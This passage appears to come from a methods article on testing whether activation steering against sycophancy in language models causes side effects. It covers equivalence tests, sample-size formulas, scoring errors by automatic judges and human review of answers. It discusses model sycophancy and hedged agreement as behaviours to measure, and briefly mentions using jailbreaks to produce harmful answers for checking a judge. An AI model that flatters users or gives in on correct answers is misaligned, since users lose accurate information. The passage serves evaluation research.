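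On the sycophancy measure, the developer also runs control directions matched on KL divergence, including some built from scrambled labels. These controls test attribution specificity, which the claim above doesn't cover. Kelkar and colleagues compared their steering vectors with random vectors of the same strength. In their Qwen model, the random vectors also reduced sycophancy on average, and the steering vectors were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations better.

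### Why "no significant change" is not enough

Suppose the developer tries 300 harmful requests without steering and a different 300 with it. The model complies with 6 of the first group and 12 of the second. The rate has doubled from 2% to 4%, but the p-value is about 0.15, so the change is not statistically significant. A report that steering "did not affect" harmful compliance would be wrong, because the test was too small to show whether it did.

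An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the change is at least as large as the tolerance, and checks whether the data contradict it. Lakens describes the usual version, which uses two one-sided tests. With a tolerance of 1 point, one test checks whether the data rule out a rise of 1 point or more, and the other does the same for a fall. If the data rule out both at the 5% level, the developer can conclude that the change is within the tolerance.

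An easier way to apply the same rule is to pass the steering if the whole 90% confidence interval for the change lies between −1 and +1 points. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error rate at its own end. In the example, the interval runs from about −0.3 to +4.3 points, so the steering fails.

A change can also pass the test even if it is statistically significant. In Gringras's study, a scaffold that alternates reasoning with actions lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. The drop was significant in a sample of tens of thousands of answers, but it was within the 2-point tolerance that Gringras had registered in advance.

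### How many prompts

For two separate groups of prompts, the number needed in each group is approximately

n = 2p(1 − p)(z₁ + z₂)² / m²

Here p is the expected rate, m is the tolerance, and z₁ and z₂ come from the normal distribution. For a 5% error rate, z₁ = 1.645. For an 80% chance of passing when steering has no effect, z₂ = 1.282. That value leaves 10% in each tail, because an unlucky sample can fail the test at either end. With a 2% rate and a 1-point tolerance,

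n = 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.01² ≈ 3,360

The developer therefore needs about 3,360 independent prompts with steering and another 3,360 without. Halving the tolerance would quadruple both numbers, to about 13,400.

If the developer cares only about a rise in harmful compliance, one of the two tests is enough. A sample can then fail by chance at only one end, so z₂ is 0.842 and n falls to about 2,420.

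Using the same prompts for both versions of the model reduces the number further. What matters then is q, the share of prompts on which steering changes the outcome in either direction:

n = q(z₁ + z₂)² / m²

If the outcomes with and without steering were unrelated, q would be 2 × 0.02 × 0.98, or 3.9%, and n would still be 3,360. The developer would only avoid writing a second set of prompts. But a model usually complies with many of the same requests before and after steering. If steering changes the outcome on only 1% of prompts, n falls to about 860. We would then expect only about nine changed outcomes, so an exact test or a simulation would be safer than this approximation. The developer can estimate q from the tuning data.

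Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, applies the paired formula to models compressed to reduce running costs. Singh uses 0.842 for z₂ even though the claim covers changes in both directions. This gives each one-sided test an 80% chance of passing, but the chance that both pass is about 60%. Singh's sample sizes are therefore too small for the stated 80% power.

Singh's data also show why the developer should report how many answers changed in each direction. In 145 of 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those 145 they got different questions right. Steering could also make a model refuse 20 harmful requests it used to answer and answer 20 others it used to refuse, leaving its refusal rate on harmful requests unchanged.

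The formulas assume that prompts are independent, which four wordings of the same request are not. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives a correction for animals from the same herd that works equally well here. If each request has b wordings and ρ is the correlation between outcomes for the same request, the developer multiplies n by

D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ

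With four wordings of each request and a correlation of 0.5, D is 2.5. The developer then needs 8,400 prompts instead of 3,360, made from 2,100 different requests.

### When nothing goes wrong

A developer may see no cases of a rare failure during testing. If a failure has probability r, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when r is about 3/n. So if 300 trials produce no failures, the true rate could still be about 1%.

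Small tests can't rule out much higher error rates. Kelkar and colleagues checked whether steering against sycophancy made a Qwen model get facts wrong, using eight true claims and eight false ones. With two of their vectors, the model gave the correct fact all 16 times. This result is encouraging but compatible with an error rate of up to 17%.

The limit is also valid only if the test would have caught any failure that occurred. When a drug trial reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it.

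### Ten tests that must all pass

The claim requires all ten equivalence tests to pass, so the developer can run each at the 5% level, without the stricter threshold researchers usually apply when they run many tests. If the claim is false, at least one measure has changed by more than its tolerance, and the developer can wrongly accept the claim only if that measure's test wrongly passes. The chance of this is at most 5%, however many other tests there are. *Sample size determination for a specific region in multiregional clinical trials* describes the same rule for drugs that must succeed on several outcomes at once.

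Requiring all ten tests to pass makes a good intervention more likely to fail. If steering had no side effects and each test had an 80% chance of passing, all ten would pass 0.8¹⁰ of the time, or about 11%. For an 80% chance of passing all ten, each test needs about a 98% chance, which raises z₂ from 1.282 to about 2.29. For harmful requests, the developer then needs about 6,070 prompts in each of two separate groups, or about 1,550 paired prompts if steering changes 1% of outcomes.

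Suppose the developer uses 1,600 paired prompts. Steering makes the model comply with 11 requests that it used to refuse, and refuse 7 that it used to answer. Compliance rises by a net 4 in 1,600, or 0.25 percentage points. The standard error is approximately √18/1,600, or 0.27 points, so the 90% interval runs from about −0.2 to +0.7 points, and the intervention passes on this measure.

### Screening a longer list

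The ten measures won't cover every side effect, so the developer also scores the model on a broad list, such as the 67 behaviours used by Ong and colleagues. The aim here is to find changes, so the developer uses ordinary significance tests. If steering changed none of the 67 behaviours, about three (67 × 0.05 = 3.35) would still appear to change at the 5% level.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by 67. This makes false alarms rare but also makes real harm harder to detect. If the developer had an 80% chance of detecting a side effect at the 5% level, that chance would fall to about 28% at the corrected level.

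Ong and colleagues used a milder correction and treated every effect that failed it as zero. That is reasonable for estimating how common side effects are, but a developer running a safety test should treat such effects as unresolved.

A better approach is to keep the 5% threshold for the screen and test each alarm again on the reserve prompts. We would expect only about 0.17 of the three or so false alarms to recur. Missing a harmful behaviour would be much worse than having to retest a few. The developer should also publish the estimates and intervals for all 67 behaviours, so that readers can see which effects the screen was too small to detect.

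### Errors in scoring

An automatic scorer can ruin the test even if the sample is large enough. Aamir and Bin Adil compared a language-model judge with a simpler program that checked whether the correct answer appeared in the text. The program underestimated how often the models gave in by 18 points for Qwen and 24 for Llama, because a model often mentions the correct answer while retracting it. Gringras found that classifying refusals by keywords would have changed four of five findings, in some cases reversing them.

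Grading with a judge can also introduce errors. In one early run, Aamir and Bin Adil's judge appeared to mark every answer correct, because the program that read its verdicts searched for the word "CORRECT", which also appears inside "INCORRECT". They noticed the error because 100% accuracy was impossible for such a small model.

Less obvious errors are more dangerous. Let p be the true rate of harmful answers, s the share of them that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Then

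measured rate = sp + f(1 − p)

If s = 0.9 and f = 0.01, a true rate of 2% gives a measured rate of about 2.8%. The measured change is the true change multiplied by s − f, or 0.89. A true rise of 1.1 points would therefore be measured as about 0.98 points, which is within a 1-point tolerance. The developer can correct for this by lowering the tolerance on the measured rate to 0.89 points.

That adjustment fails if steering also changes the judge's accuracy. Suppose steering makes harmful answers blunter, and the judge detects only 70% of them. If the true rate rises 1.2 points, from 2% to 3.2%, the measured rate rises only 0.4 points, from 2.8% to 3.2%.

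People should therefore check the judge separately on steered and unsteered answers, without knowing which is which. For harmful requests, a random sample of 200 answers would include only about four harmful ones, which is too few. The developer can use jailbreaks to produce a few hundred harmful answers from each version of the model and count how many the judge catches.

### Behaviours nobody listed

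The developer should also read the answers, as Lewis and colleagues advise neuroscientists to watch their animals. In this test, two people read 300 pairs of answers, one steered and one not, in random order. They describe any difference they notice before learning which answers were steered.

Random pairs show what steering usually does, but they can easily miss a rare effect. Even if the readers find no instance of an effect in 300 pairs, it could still occur in 1% of cases. They therefore also read the 100 pairs in which steering changed the token probabilities most. They treat anything they find there as a hypothesis and test it on the reserve prompts.

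Reading the responses may also reveal sycophancy that the main score misses. *Beacon* (2025) reports that steering reduced openly emotional agreement, and that the remaining errors were more often hedged answers that avoided conflict. Only 11 errors remained, so this is weak evidence, but it is a good reason to check whether steering has replaced open agreement with hedged answers such as "there are many views".

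### Published proposals

The design meets most of the requirements for steering experiments in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2024). Those requirements are to test open-ended answers, account for the model's token probabilities, make results comparable across behaviours, and compare the steered model with a baseline.

The method uses prompts with two prewritten continuations, one that shows the target behaviour and one that shows its opposite, and measures separately how much steering changes the likelihood of each. For example, a vector for short-term thinking made both kinds of continuation less likely, but reduced the likelihood of the opposite kind more. A score based only on the gap between them would have made this look like a success.

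The constructed test uses token probabilities only to choose which answers people read, so adding this measurement would improve it. But its open-ended answers are closer to real use. Pres and colleagues scored continuations written by GPT-4, not by the steered Llama model, and acknowledge that this only partly meets their first requirement.

Their four requirements don't include side effects, although they did test for one. They report that a sycophancy vector had "virtually no effect" on the model's preference for truthful continuations over false ones. The changes were small, about 0.01 on their scale. But they used 50 prompts and didn't say how large a change would be acceptable, so the result doesn't rule out an effect large enough to matter.

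In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later found both partly right. To resolve such conflicts sooner, the paper proposes a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed experiments and criticisms at any time, and trace each claim to the evidence behind it.

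Lan and colleagues offer example guidelines, such as testing against scrambled labels, reporting failures, and evaluating steering on diverse benchmarks. These fit the constructed test but don't specify tolerances or sample sizes. They avoid a fixed list of rules, partly because passing a checklist can make work seem more rigorous than it is. That risk applies here too, since a developer could pass all ten tests by choosing loose tolerances and easy prompts.

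The best protection is to publish enough for others to repeat the analysis with stricter choices. Singh recommends stating the tolerance, running the paired test, reporting how many answers changed, giving the required sample size, and releasing every individual result. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and found none with a tolerance stated in advance and none with the individual results released.

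### Outcomes and conclusions

| Outcome | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| The model gives up correct answers at least 10 points less often, and all ten measures pass | Steering works on prompts like these, and none of the ten measures changes by more than its tolerance |
| The same, but control directions work as well | The intervention may be usable, but the effect may not depend on what the direction represents |
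| The interval for the main gain includes values below 10 points | The test has not shown a worthwhile gain |
| The interval for a side effect includes zero but extends beyond the tolerance | The result for that measure is unresolved, and a larger test on new prompts is necessary |
| The interval excludes zero but stays within the tolerance | Steering has a real side effect, but a small enough one to accept |
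| The whole interval lies beyond the tolerance on the harmful side | Steering has an unacceptable side effect at this strength |
| The model gives up less often, but also agrees less with users who are right or accepts fewer valid corrections | Steering has made the model more contrary or stubborn |
| All tests pass in chat, but some fail in long conversations or with tools | The evidence supports steering only in short chats |
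| The prompt works as well, with smaller side effects | The prompt is the better choice for this purpose |
| An alarm from the 67-behaviour screen recurs on the reserve prompts | Steering has another side effect, which needs its own tolerance and test |
| The screen and the readers find nothing | Large, common side effects are unlikely on prompts like these, but rare ones and those in other situations remain possible |
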